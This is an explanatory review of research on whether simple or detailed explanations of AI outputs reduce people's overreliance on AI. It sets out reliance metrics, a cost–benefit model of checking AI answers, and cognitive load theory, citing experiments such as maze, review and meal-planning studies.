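# Simple or detailed explanations of AI outputs: what task difficulty and mental load change

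## What counts as a simple explanation, and how reliance on AI is measured

AI systems that help people make decisions usually give more than an answer. A program that rates loan applicants may list the facts that most affected its rating, and a chatbot that answers a medical question will normally add a paragraph of reasons. An explanation here means anything a system shows with its answer to indicate why it gave that answer or to support it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that designs these explanations, hoped they would help people notice when an answer is wrong.

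Researchers disagree about how much effort an explanation should require from its reader. One view is that simple explanations work best, especially on hard tasks, because people will check an AI answer if checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves. Helena Vasconcelos, then a Stanford undergraduate, gave an everyday example in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). A professor who explains something complicated in a complicated way has not helped much, she said, while an easy explanation encourages the student to check whether it makes sense. Similarly, a traveler might ask an assistant for a route with one change. Finding it among hundreds of flights is tedious, but the traveler can check the answer from one line with the two flight numbers and times, and a page of commentary would only slow that down.

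The other view is that detailed explanations make people think critically, provided the detail does not overload them. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of AI advice on managing diabetes, attributes this effect to textual explanations. As an everyday example, suppose an AI assistant tells a homeowner that a damp patch is caused by condensation. The explanation "cold wall, poor airflow" sounds right but doesn't help the homeowner rule out a leak. A fuller explanation would add that a leak would spread after rain, while condensation comes and goes with the cold, so the homeowner could check which pattern the patch follows.

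### Four meanings of "simple"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simple", which can mean at least four things. An explanation may be called simple because it contains little information, because it is easy to take in, because it helps a person easily check whether the AI's answer is right, or because its author left something out.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether a forty-page lease allows a dog, and the system answers yes. Clause 14 does allow one dog. Clause 31 bans dogs above the ground floor, and the tenant lives on the third, so the answer is wrong. The system could support it in any of these ways:

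| Explanation shown with the answer "yes" | Information | Reading cost | Checking cost | Omits clause 31? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leases of this kind usually allow pets" | little | low | high | yes |
| Clause 14, quoted | little | low | high | yes |
| References to both clauses in legal shorthand | little | high | medium | no |
| Both clauses, quoted | little | low | low | no |
| The whole lease, with both clauses in yellow | much | low | low | no |
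| Three pages on every clause about animals | much | high | medium | no |

A designer told to "keep it simple" could justify any of the first four explanations. Of these, only the pair of quoted clauses would quickly show the tenant the mistake. The yellow marks in the full lease would do the same, but with far more text on the screen. Quoting clause 14 alone is the riskiest option, because the tenant can confirm in seconds that the words are there and may mistake this for checking the answer. Only a search of the remaining pages would expose the error.

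*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), discussed more fully below, includes a similar case. The AI wrongly classified a book review as positive. Its explanation highlighted the most positive sentence, near the start, and one version also highlighted the most negative sentence. The researchers note that without the second highlight, a reader could easily stop at the first and miss the negative ending.

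A system can be simple and still be hard for people to understand. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Participants were good at predicting even systems built on large language models when the ranking followed a single familiar idea that they and the system applied in the same way, but they failed to predict some rules that only counted terms.

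### The common forms of explanation

Most experiments have used one of a few forms of explanation. One is highlighting, which marks parts of the AI's input. For product reviews, Bansal and colleagues colored the influential words, which they identified with LIME, a method that estimates after a prediction how much each word contributed to it.

Feature scores do something similar for tables of facts. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to judge from eight attributes, such as age and years of education, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanation was a bar chart with orange bars for attributes that made a high income more likely in the model's calculation and blue bars for those that made it less likely. Longer bars meant larger contributions.

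Written reasons justify the answer in ordinary sentences. They can be as short as the two-sentence justifications that Bansal and colleagues attached to law school admission questions, or run to several paragraphs. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, is often even longer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

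The form of an explanation does not determine how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares two uses of highlighted text. When the AI answers a factual question from a trusted source, the highlighted passage contains the answer, so the reader can check it by reading the passage. When the AI judges whether a review is favorable, the highlighted words show what influenced the model, which may be reassuring, but the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations in the literature are of the second kind, describing how the AI reached its answer without giving people a way to verify it.

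### What makes a task hard

"Hard task" also needs a careful definition. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, define a task's complexity by the number of separate pieces of information it requires, the number of steps, and any change in either over time. They deliberately leave out the person's ability. They reviewed 127 articles on human–AI decision making and found little evidence that the experimenters had considered or controlled complexity, which makes it difficult to apply a result from one task to another.

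The relevant difficulty in the dispute about explanations is how hard the task is for the person without AI. At least three things can make it hard.

A task can be hard because it requires a long search. In a large maze, each step is easy, but a person may have to try many routes. Fok and Weld compare such tasks with a class of computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, deciding whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two connected points match can take a search that grows exponentially with the network's size. A finished coloring can be checked in one pass along the connections. A path drawn through a maze is also quick to check, since the effort grows only with the path's length. If the path runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but another path may still exist.

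Ambiguous evidence also makes a task hard. The facts about a defendant may fit on one page and still not settle whether the defendant will commit another crime. No explanation, short or long, lets a judge confirm the prediction when making the decision. Experimenters often exclude ambiguous cases on purpose. Bansal and colleagues chose only unambiguous reviews, because they could not have scored anyone's decision without a clear right answer.

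The remaining source of difficulty is missing knowledge. Someone asked to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient on a plate will struggle without knowing what the foods contain. An explanation can supply the missing fact, but the reader then has to decide whether to believe it, so the effort of checking depends heavily on whether a cited source supports it.

Simple explanations on hard tasks are therefore most likely to help when the difficulty lies in finding the relevant information. When the evidence is ambiguous, making an explanation as short and quick to read as possible may not make the AI's output any easier to check.

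### Overreliance, underreliance and accuracy

To see whether an explanation helped, researchers sort decisions by two facts: whether the AI answer was right, and whether the person accepted it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and many others use these categories:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
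| **AI answer is right** | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

A person's overreliance rate is the fraction of wrong AI answers they accept, and their underreliance rate is the fraction of right AI answers they reject.

Both rates are necessary because two people can rely on the AI differently and still have the same accuracy. If the AI is wrong on 6 of 30 questions, Person A, who accepts every answer, gets 24 right. Person B corrects 5 of the 6 wrong answers but also replaces 5 of the 24 right answers with wrong ones, and so gets 24 right too.

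| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final score | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 24 | 100% | 0% |
| Person B | 19 of 24 | 1 of 6 | 24 | about 17% | about 21% |

An explanation that turned every Person A into a Person B would greatly change people's behavior without changing the average score. Which person is preferable depends on the consequences of their errors. If accepting a mistake means a wrong drug and a needless rejection means ten more minutes of work, B is a much better colleague.

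Published reliance figures still need careful reading. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance, and the formulas varied. In most of these experiments, people answered first, then saw the AI answer and could revise their own, so researchers could measure how often they switched. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 questions. A person first makes the same mistake on 4 of them and answers the other 6 correctly, but then switches to the AI answer on 3 of those 6. She has accepted 7 of the 10 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 70%. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only the 3 harmful switches and divides them by all the questions on which she first disagreed with the AI. If she had also disagreed with 6 of its right answers, the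 result is 3 out of 12, or 25%, for the same behavior.

People who reject an AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) therefore counted acceptance of the AI's mistakes separately from people's other mistakes. When the AI erred in their meal task, participants who saw a plain display of its suggestion and explanation chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time, a different wrong ingredient 27% of the time, and the right one only 8% of the time.

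The two-by-two table also handles some cases badly. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, point out that it treats every output as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a generated summary or piece of code is often partly right. Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by deferring to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the table still records overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. This objection has less force in the many experiments where the AI gets a fifth or a quarter of the questions wrong.

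### Measuring the person and the load

People differ in how much they like thinking hard, so a demanding explanation may suit some better than others. The usual measure is Need for Cognition, a questionnaire score for how much someone engages in and enjoys effortful thinking. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) reports that the psychologists Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements for the original questionnaire and kept the 34 that separated university teachers from assembly-line workers. An 18-statement version became common, and the 2018 paper cut it to six. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, for instance whether they try to avoid situations that call for thinking in depth. The score measures a lasting trait, so it cannot show whether a person thought hard about a particular explanation.

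Cognitive load, the demand on working memory at a given moment, is also usually self-reported. The most widely used instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a test of infusion pumps with critical care nurses, describes the common short form, which scores each scale from 0 to 100 without weighting them. Some studies use fewer questions. Buçinca and colleagues used only one, which asked for agreement with a sentence about whether the task was difficult. Others include questions about the explanation itself. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) has separate questions on how hard the explanation's information is to understand and how hard it is to tell the important parts from the rest.

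In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants reported less mental demand once they had explanations, whichever of three formats they saw. A lower rating may mean that the explanations made the thinking easier, or that people did less of it. The meal experiment gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, because people who rated the task as more demanding did worse when the AI was right but were better at finding the correct ingredient when it was wrong. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the idea that catching mistakes takes effort that people notice.

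### The early results

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, because people who had an AI system with explanations decided more accurately than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87% and the two together about 75%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, whether or not they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

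So the researchers used an AI that was about as accurate as people working without it. Their study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission questions that test logical reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either for the AI's answer alone or for its top two answers. An adaptive version explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

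On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations produced no detectable further improvement. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed. In the two review tasks, explanations written by a person did not help significantly more than the AI's own, so poor machine-made highlights probably don't fully explain the lack of improvement.

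Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious to most people that they learned to discount the AI. Participants did report ignoring the AI most often in this task.

Everyone in the comparison saw a confidence score, so the study shows that explanations gave no measurable benefit beyond that score. This is a stricter test than comparing explanations with a bare answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did compare them with a bare answer, and their bar charts changed neither how often people switched to the AI's prediction nor how accurate they were. But with nine people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong about a plate, people without AI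 found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people with the plain AI display. Every AI condition included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this drop, only that they did not prevent it.

Wider surveys show a similar pattern. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decision performance between people whose AI help came with explanations and people whose AI help did not. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 combinations of study and task. In five, they credited explanations with making the person and the AI perform better together than either did alone, and they judged that in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. They already knew the results when they made that judgment, so the pattern is a hypothesis that still needed a direct test.

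More recent studies show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people's accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation, while their confidence rose.

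Explanations give people more information for catching an AI's mistakes, but people who saw them mostly caught no more mistakes than people who saw only the answer, and sometimes caught fewer. Buçinca and colleagues attributed this to people seldom working through each explanation and instead taking its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked at the same studies and attributed the result to the tasks, on which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the work without it.

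## The cost–benefit argument for simple explanations on hard tasks

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the early results using an argument from behavioral economics that people tend to avoid mental effort when the reward doesn't justify it. Someone who receives an AI answer can rely on it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth choosing. Explanations can make the most difference on hard tasks, because checking an answer without one may take as much work as solving the problem from scratch.

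### Thinking as a cost

Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work, but had hardly tested the idea directly. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, using two decks of cards. Each card showed a number, and participants judged either whether it was even or whether it was below five, depending on its color. In one deck the color usually stayed the same from turn to turn, while in the other it usually changed, so participants had to keep switching tasks. The 43 participants could draw from either deck on each of 500 turns, and on average they chose the easier one 68% of the time. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't choosing it to finish early. Even those who made more mistakes on the easier deck preferred it.

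Other experiments measured what people will give up or endure to avoid mental effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* introduced a method called cognitive effort discounting, in which people choose between a demanding task for a fixed sum and an easier one for less. Researchers adjust the smaller sum until the person has no preference, and the difference between the sums is what avoiding the effort is worth to that person. People gave up substantial rewards, and more as the task's memory load increased. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants could avoid a difficult memory task by accepting painful heat. They chose the heat about 28% of the time even at its strongest level, set at 80 on a 100-point pain scale.

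People also adjust their mental effort to the reward. In *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control*, Kool and Botvinick (2014) had people divide 40 minutes between two tasks with photographs of faces. The demanding task, in which they had to notice when a face matched the one three earlier, earned them M&M's, while the easy task earned nothing. In a second session, the researchers halved the reward but gave each person enough candy in advance to end up with the same total if they divided their time as before. People spent 29% more time on the easy task and ended up with 6% less candy. They were responding to what an extra minute of thinking would earn. They also chose a mixture of work and rest, which suggests that a person with a long list of AI answers might check some and accept the others without checking.

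None of this shows that people always avoid thinking. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out that the harder deck in the card experiment earned participants nothing extra, so they had no reason to choose it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, review evidence that effort can also make an outcome more rewarding, and Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, suggest that boredom sometimes outweighs the wish to avoid work. The argument about explanations fits these findings, because enjoyment makes checking less of a burden. But results from a puzzle people enjoy may overstate how willing they would be to check an insurance form.

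### Relying, checking or doing the task alone

Decision researchers have long described an effort–accuracy trade-off, in which a rough method can be better than a precise one if it saves enough work. Vasconcelos and colleagues apply this idea to AI answers. Relying on the AI's answer takes almost no effort and makes the person as accurate as the AI. Checking the answer takes more effort but should make the person more accurate. Doing the task alone takes full effort and limits accuracy to the person's own ability.

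Liao's lecture slides, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, present a simpler model that leaves out effort. The value of relying on the AI is PR − (1 − P)L, where P is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, R is the reward for a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. The value of not relying has the same form, with the person's estimate of their own accuracy in place of P. In this model, people rely badly because they misjudge one of the probabilities or the stakes.

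To bring in effort, replace P with the accuracy a person would reach by checking, and subtract the cost of doing so. Checking is then worth more than relying if:

> (accuracy when checking − AI accuracy) × reward > checking cost

"Reward" here means the full difference between being right and being wrong, R + L, in the same units as the cost. The left side is the gain from checking. An explanation can change the decision by lowering the cost on the right or by raising the accuracy that checking achieves. If it does neither, the person has no more reason to check than before.

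The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who checks ends up right 98% of the time, and the reward for a right answer is 10. The gain from checking is (0.98 − 0.80) × 10 = 1.8. The table compares this gain with the cost of checking for an easy and a hard task, then repeats the comparison with a larger reward and with a more accurate AI.

| Task and help given | Checking cost | AI 80% accurate, reward 10: gain 1.8 | AI 80% accurate, reward 40: gain 7.2 | AI 97% accurate, reward 10: gain 0.1 |
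|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answer only | 1.0 | check | check | rely |
| Easy, with explanation | 0.9 | check | check | rely |
| Hard, answer only | 6 | rely | check | rely |
| Hard, with clear highlight | 1.5 | check | check | rely |
| Hard, with laborious text | 5 | rely | check | rely |

With the smaller reward and the less accurate AI, people check the easy task with or without an explanation. On the hard task, an answer without an explanation takes too much effort to check. The laborious text saves some effort, but only the clear highlight saves enough to make people check. When the reward rises to 40, people check in every case, so the highlight saves them work without changing whether they check.

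An explanation can therefore make no difference either because people would check the AI's output anyway or because they don't check it even with the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues use both possibilities to account for the results of Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that the reviews may have been too easy to need an explanation, and that the explanations for the law school questions may have been too complicated to be useful. This is plausible, but they had no separate measurement of how much effort checking took in that study. Without one, a supporter of the theory can explain almost any disappointing result by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. A better test is to vary the effort deliberately and predict what people will do.

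The inequality also compares only checking the AI's output with relying on it, but a person can ignore the output too. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes this option in a model of people reading research papers. In the model, readers should check a result only if they are unsure enough that trusting it would be risky, but confident enough that it may prove useful. Suppose a correct result is worth 10, a wrong one does 10 of damage, and the effort of checking subtracts 1.5. Checking is then the best choice if the reader thinks the result has between a 15% and an 85% chance of being right. If the effort subtracts 5, this range shrinks to a single point, 50%, and readers do at least as well by either trusting or ignoring the result. An explanation that is laborious to check could therefore lead one person to accept everything and another to reject everything, depending on what they already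 thought of the AI.

### The five predictions

Vasconcelos and colleagues derived five predictions from their argument:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone.
2. The less effort an explanation takes to understand, the lower the overreliance.
3. The more money people earn for a correct answer, the lower the overreliance.
4. The harder the task, the more people value the AI's explanation.
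5. The less effort an explanation takes to understand, the more people value the AI.

The first three predictions concern behavior, and each follows from changing one term of the inequality. A harder task increases the effort of checking an answer without an explanation, a clearer explanation reduces the effort of checking with help, and more money raises the gain. The last two predictions concern what people would give up to have the help, which the researchers measured with a version of cognitive effort discounting. Their maze experiments supported all five, though explanations clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes.

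The first prediction assumes that the explanation stays easy to check as the task gets harder. This is true of a path drawn through a maze, but often not of ambiguous evidence. In the worked example, if the explanation for a hard task took 4 units of effort to check, people would do no more checking than if they had no explanation.

The table also makes the choice look more abrupt than it would be in a group. People differ in how tiring they find a task and how much they care about the reward, so some would check at an effort level of 1.5 and others would not. The predictions are therefore about the average rate at which people accept wrong answers. A small reduction in effort may affect only people who were already close to checking.

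### More accurate AI, less checking

The last column of the table matters most as AI systems improve. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point, for a gain of 0.1. None of the explanations makes checking easy enough to be worth that gain. Even with the clear highlight, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is more than 83% accurate. At 97%, the person would check only if the reward exceeded 150 or the checking cost fell below 0.1.

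A person who starts from a better answer might end up more than 98% accurate. If checking always caught nine out of ten of the AI's mistakes, as it could in the original example, it would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.7%. The gain would be 0.27, still less than any checking cost in the table.

A better AI can lead to slightly more mistakes in the final answers. With the 80% accurate AI and the clear highlight, the person checks and gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, but with the 97% accurate AI, they stop checking and get 3 in 100 wrong. Overreliance rises to 100%, yet the choice is sensible because it saves 1.5 of effort per answer and loses only 0.1 of reward. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how long workers spend checking AI drafts, has a similar result in which a better AI model lets slightly more errors through under some assumptions.

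Whether this is a problem depends on who bears the loss from mistakes. Suppose a clerk earns 10 for each correct decision, but a wrong one costs the applicant 400. Checking the 97% accurate AI gains the clerk only 0.1, which is less than the 1.5 in effort that checking with the highlight takes. If the applicant's loss counted, the gain would be 4. A clear explanation would then make checking worthwhile for the clerk and applicant combined, but the clerk would still have no reason to use it. The employer would have to reward careful work or require the check.

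That reward may need to grow over time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It also notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors. If so, people would catch fewer than the assumed nine in ten mistakes when mistakes are rare, and the gain from checking would shrink further.

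People who stop checking also stop learning how accurate the AI is. *Counting the Bandages* stresses that workers don't know an AI's error rate in advance and must estimate it from drafts they have checked. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), people can sensibly copy an assistant that they have always found to be right, while those who have seen an automated aid make mistakes check it more. But a person who began copying last year's assistant may not notice that this year's is worse, or that their questions have become harder. Occasional checks are worth more than the inequality implies, because each one also helps the person decide how much to check later.

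Designers can make AI outputs very quick and easy to check. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that sources, tests and other verification aids will reduce both the errors that get through and the total time spent, whereas greater accuracy alone will mainly save time. People who used an explanation with a weaker AI may not read the same explanation with a stronger one.

### Easy to check is not the same as brief

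Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Partial verification can be enough if the explanation sufficiently reduces the effort of checking.

Two imagined changes to the maze task show how the cost–benefit argument differs from a preference for brevity. In the first, the AI highlights only 90% of the path to the exit. Fok and Weld expect this to help, because the person can easily find the remaining tenth. In the second, the maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route from the start. If the AI names an exit and draws only the route to it, the person still has to find the other two routes. They expect that explanation to fail, but think drawing the shortest route to each exit would succeed, even though it contains about three times as much information.

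The fuller drawing makes most of the answer easy to check, because a person can see that each route is open and compare the routes' lengths. But they still have to trust that the AI didn't miss a shorter route to one of the exits, since checking that is as hard as it was without the drawing.

Verifiability also differs from faithfulness, which means that an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. The weights of a large linear model may be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use them to check a decision. Conversely, an AI might justify an answer in a different way from how it found it. Fok and Weld think such a justification is good enough for that decision if it lets the reader confirm the answer. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer who wants to know whether the system will work on other cases.

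A description of the AI's process can still expose a blatant mistake. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But if the AI is wrong for a believable reason, the explanation won't expose the mistake. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis or have to start again from the scan, saving no time.

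How easily someone can verify an answer depends partly on what they know. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem-solving, which found that a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognize a correct solution. A programmer may confirm a short proof of a bug in seconds, while a customer can't check it at all. A longer explanation that defines the terms could take the customer less effort to check.

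### Do people really choose this way?

The argument holds only if people have some idea of how much effort checking will take. In the maze experiments, participants first practiced with the AI and learned whether their answers were correct, so they could discover how hard its explanations were to use. Someone reading a chatbot's answer to an unfamiliar question has to guess. A long explanation may look tiring even if its second sentence contains a decisive check, which the person will find only by starting to read. Designers could help by putting the quickest check first.

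A chatbot user may also have easier ways to check an answer than using the explanation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) observes that people using decision aids often have no practical way to verify an answer at the time, whereas chatbot users can quickly look up a fact elsewhere or ask for another response. If a web search takes ten seconds, an explanation that takes a minute to check adds little. The paper also questions the common assumption that people check more simply because they trust less. The inequality gives one reason to agree, since a person can trust an AI highly and still check it when checking takes almost no effort.

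People don't have to make this calculation consciously. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the maze research, describes overreliance as resulting from an "unconscious strategic choice". The card experiment shows how that might work. Twelve participants said they had never noticed that one deck required more switching, even after the researchers told them, yet they chose the easier deck 71% of the time. People can respond to effort without being able to report it, so asking them why they accepted an AI answer may not reveal the reason.

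But an unconscious choice may respond to the wrong things. The card players developed their preference over hundreds of turns. If people similarly learn a general habit of accepting an AI's answers, one unusually clear explanation may not interrupt it. This is compatible with the rival view that people accept AI answers through quick intuition unless something makes them stop and think.

People may also misjudge what they gain by checking. The inequality uses the AI's actual accuracy, but people act on the accuracy they believe it has, which an explanation can change. Suppose the clear highlight makes the 80% accurate AI look 90% accurate. The gain from checking then appears to fall from 1.8 to 0.8, below the cost of 1.5, so the person relies on the AI without checking, even though checking was worth the effort. Passi and colleagues report that people often treat the fluency, length and speed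 of generated text as signs of accuracy, so a polished explanation could have this effect whether it is long or short. This could also help explain why, in some studies, explanations made people accept more wrong answers, which a change in checking cost alone would not produce.

A simple explanation can also discourage checking if it is easy to read but exposes no error. Suppose reading a one-line reason takes an effort of 0.2 and leaves the person no more accurate than the AI. Reading it wastes a little effort. But if the person believes that reading it counts as checking, it seems to offer the full gain of 1.8 for an effort of only 0.2, compared with 1.5 for a real check. The person then reads the explanation instead of doing the check it was supposed to encourage.

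*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers some evidence of this danger. The researchers asked people to judge whether AI answers were true, using source PDFs. Some also saw passages retrieved from the documents, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster without making them less accurate. But compared with people who had only the PDFs, those with the written explanation accepted more of the AI's answers, while those with the retrieved passages accepted fewer. The written explanation also increased acceptance of answers the AI had synthesized, and the researchers suggest that participants may have taken the easy option when an answer was hard to check.

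## The cognitive-load argument for detailed explanations, and its limits

The argument for detailed explanations comes from research on learning and concerns how much people can think about at once, whereas the cost–benefit argument concerns how much effort they are willing to put into checking. People can use a fuller explanation to test an AI answer only if they have attention to spare. Educational psychologists have studied this limit since the 1980s under the name cognitive load theory.

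### Working memory and the three loads

Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, base cognitive load theory on the difference between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now and can handle only a few new items for a short time. Familiar knowledge from long-term memory puts almost no strain on it. For example, a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as a single item, while someone just learning to read English has to piece together individual squiggles.

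The strain on working memory depends on how many pieces a person must consider together, which cognitive load theorists call element interactivity. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) compares learning foreign vocabulary with solving 2x + 5 = 3. A student can learn the word for "cat" without thinking about any other word, so a long list may take weeks to learn but demands little of working memory at any moment. The equation is much shorter, but a beginner must keep track of more than a dozen symbols and relations at once. Someone fluent in algebra sees the equation and its solution as one familiar item.

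A task can therefore be difficult without causing much cognitive load, and the load differs from person to person. Salimzadeh and colleagues defined task complexity without including the person, but *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* includes what the person already knows. Researchers can count the interacting pieces in the material, but they have to estimate a person's knowledge from tests or a teacher's judgment.

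The theory has three kinds of load. Intrinsic load depends on the material and on what the person already knows. For the tenant who wants a dog, it is the work of combining the lease's two clauses on dogs with the fact that the flat is on the third floor. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, for example when the tenant has to remember clause 14 while searching for clause 31. Germane load is the working memory used to understand the material.

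In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated germane load as a separate load that replaced extraneous load when a teacher improved the presentation. The total load should then have stayed the same, but many studies found that it fell. They now describe germane load as the share of working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load, which adds nothing to the total. Extra detail in an explanation is therefore productive only if it bears on the problem, not just because it makes people work harder.

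### Do the loads add up?

Cognitive load theorists usually add intrinsic and extraneous load and expect learning to suffer when the total exceeds working memory. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, accepts that working memory is limited but doubts that the loads are separate enough to add. For example, a student can learn a lot by working out how a graph and a formula for the same relationship correspond, even though one of them looks redundant and would therefore count as extraneous. Effort spent understanding the material may also make deeper learning easier, so the loads can affect each other.

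De Jong also objects that some definitions are circular, because they call load germane if it helps learning and extraneous if it interferes. Someone who favors detailed explanations could likewise call the effort of reading them germane when people catch more mistakes and extraneous when they don't. To avoid this, researchers have to specify in advance how much spare capacity people have and which details are relevant.

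Measuring spare capacity is difficult. Many studies ask learners to rate their mental effort once, on a single scale. De Jong compares one experiment in which the most successful group averaged about 3 out of 7 with another in which the least successful group averaged 2.5. No rating on the scale marks the point of overload. An average for a whole session can also hide a short period of overload.

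### The case for a fuller explanation

Suppose a shop cuts a $100 price by 20% and later raises it by 20%, and an AI assistant gives the final price as $100. A brief explanation might be that the rise cancels the cut. This sounds right but gives the reader nothing specific to check. A fuller explanation might be that the cut takes off $20, leaving $80, and the rise then adds $20. The reader can notice that 20% of $80 is only $16, so the final price is $96.

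The extra steps help here because each contains a claim that could be false, and following them is also work on the problem. *Cognitive-Load Theory* (Paas and van Merriënboer, 2020) describes the field's aim as replacing unproductive load with productive load, and a supporter of detail could say that the worked figures do this.

*Engaging with AI*, the study of advice on diabetes meals, also relies on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A shopper might accept "the rise cancels the cut" by intuition, while the figures give them a reason to slow down and calculate.

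But people don't have to calculate anything from the figures. *Engaging with AI* says that people weigh the effort of deliberate thinking against its benefits, and accept the AI's suggestion if the effort seems too great. This is close to the cost–benefit argument, and it means a long explanation could discourage the thinking it was supposed to encourage. According to the same study, people under time pressure may ignore written explanations.

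Applying cognitive load theory to AI raises another problem. The theorists mostly study students who learn from correct material, so anything that helps a student absorb it is an improvement. But an AI explanation may be wrong, and if its steps are clear and plausible, a reader could understand all of them and come away believing something false. Productive effort therefore has to include looking for reasons to reject the explanation.

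### Desirable difficulties

The argument for detail also draws on desirable difficulties, the psychologist Robert Bjork's term for obstacles that slow learners down but help them remember more later. Chen and colleagues review several kinds. Students who take a quiz usually remember more than students who spend the time rereading, by an average of about half a standard deviation in two meta-analyses. Students also tend to remember an answer better if they produce it themselves, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies.

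These results support long explanations less than they might seem to, because the students who benefited had to produce something, and they were compared with students who read. A person reading an AI explanation is more like the students who read, however long the explanation is. The research better supports asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

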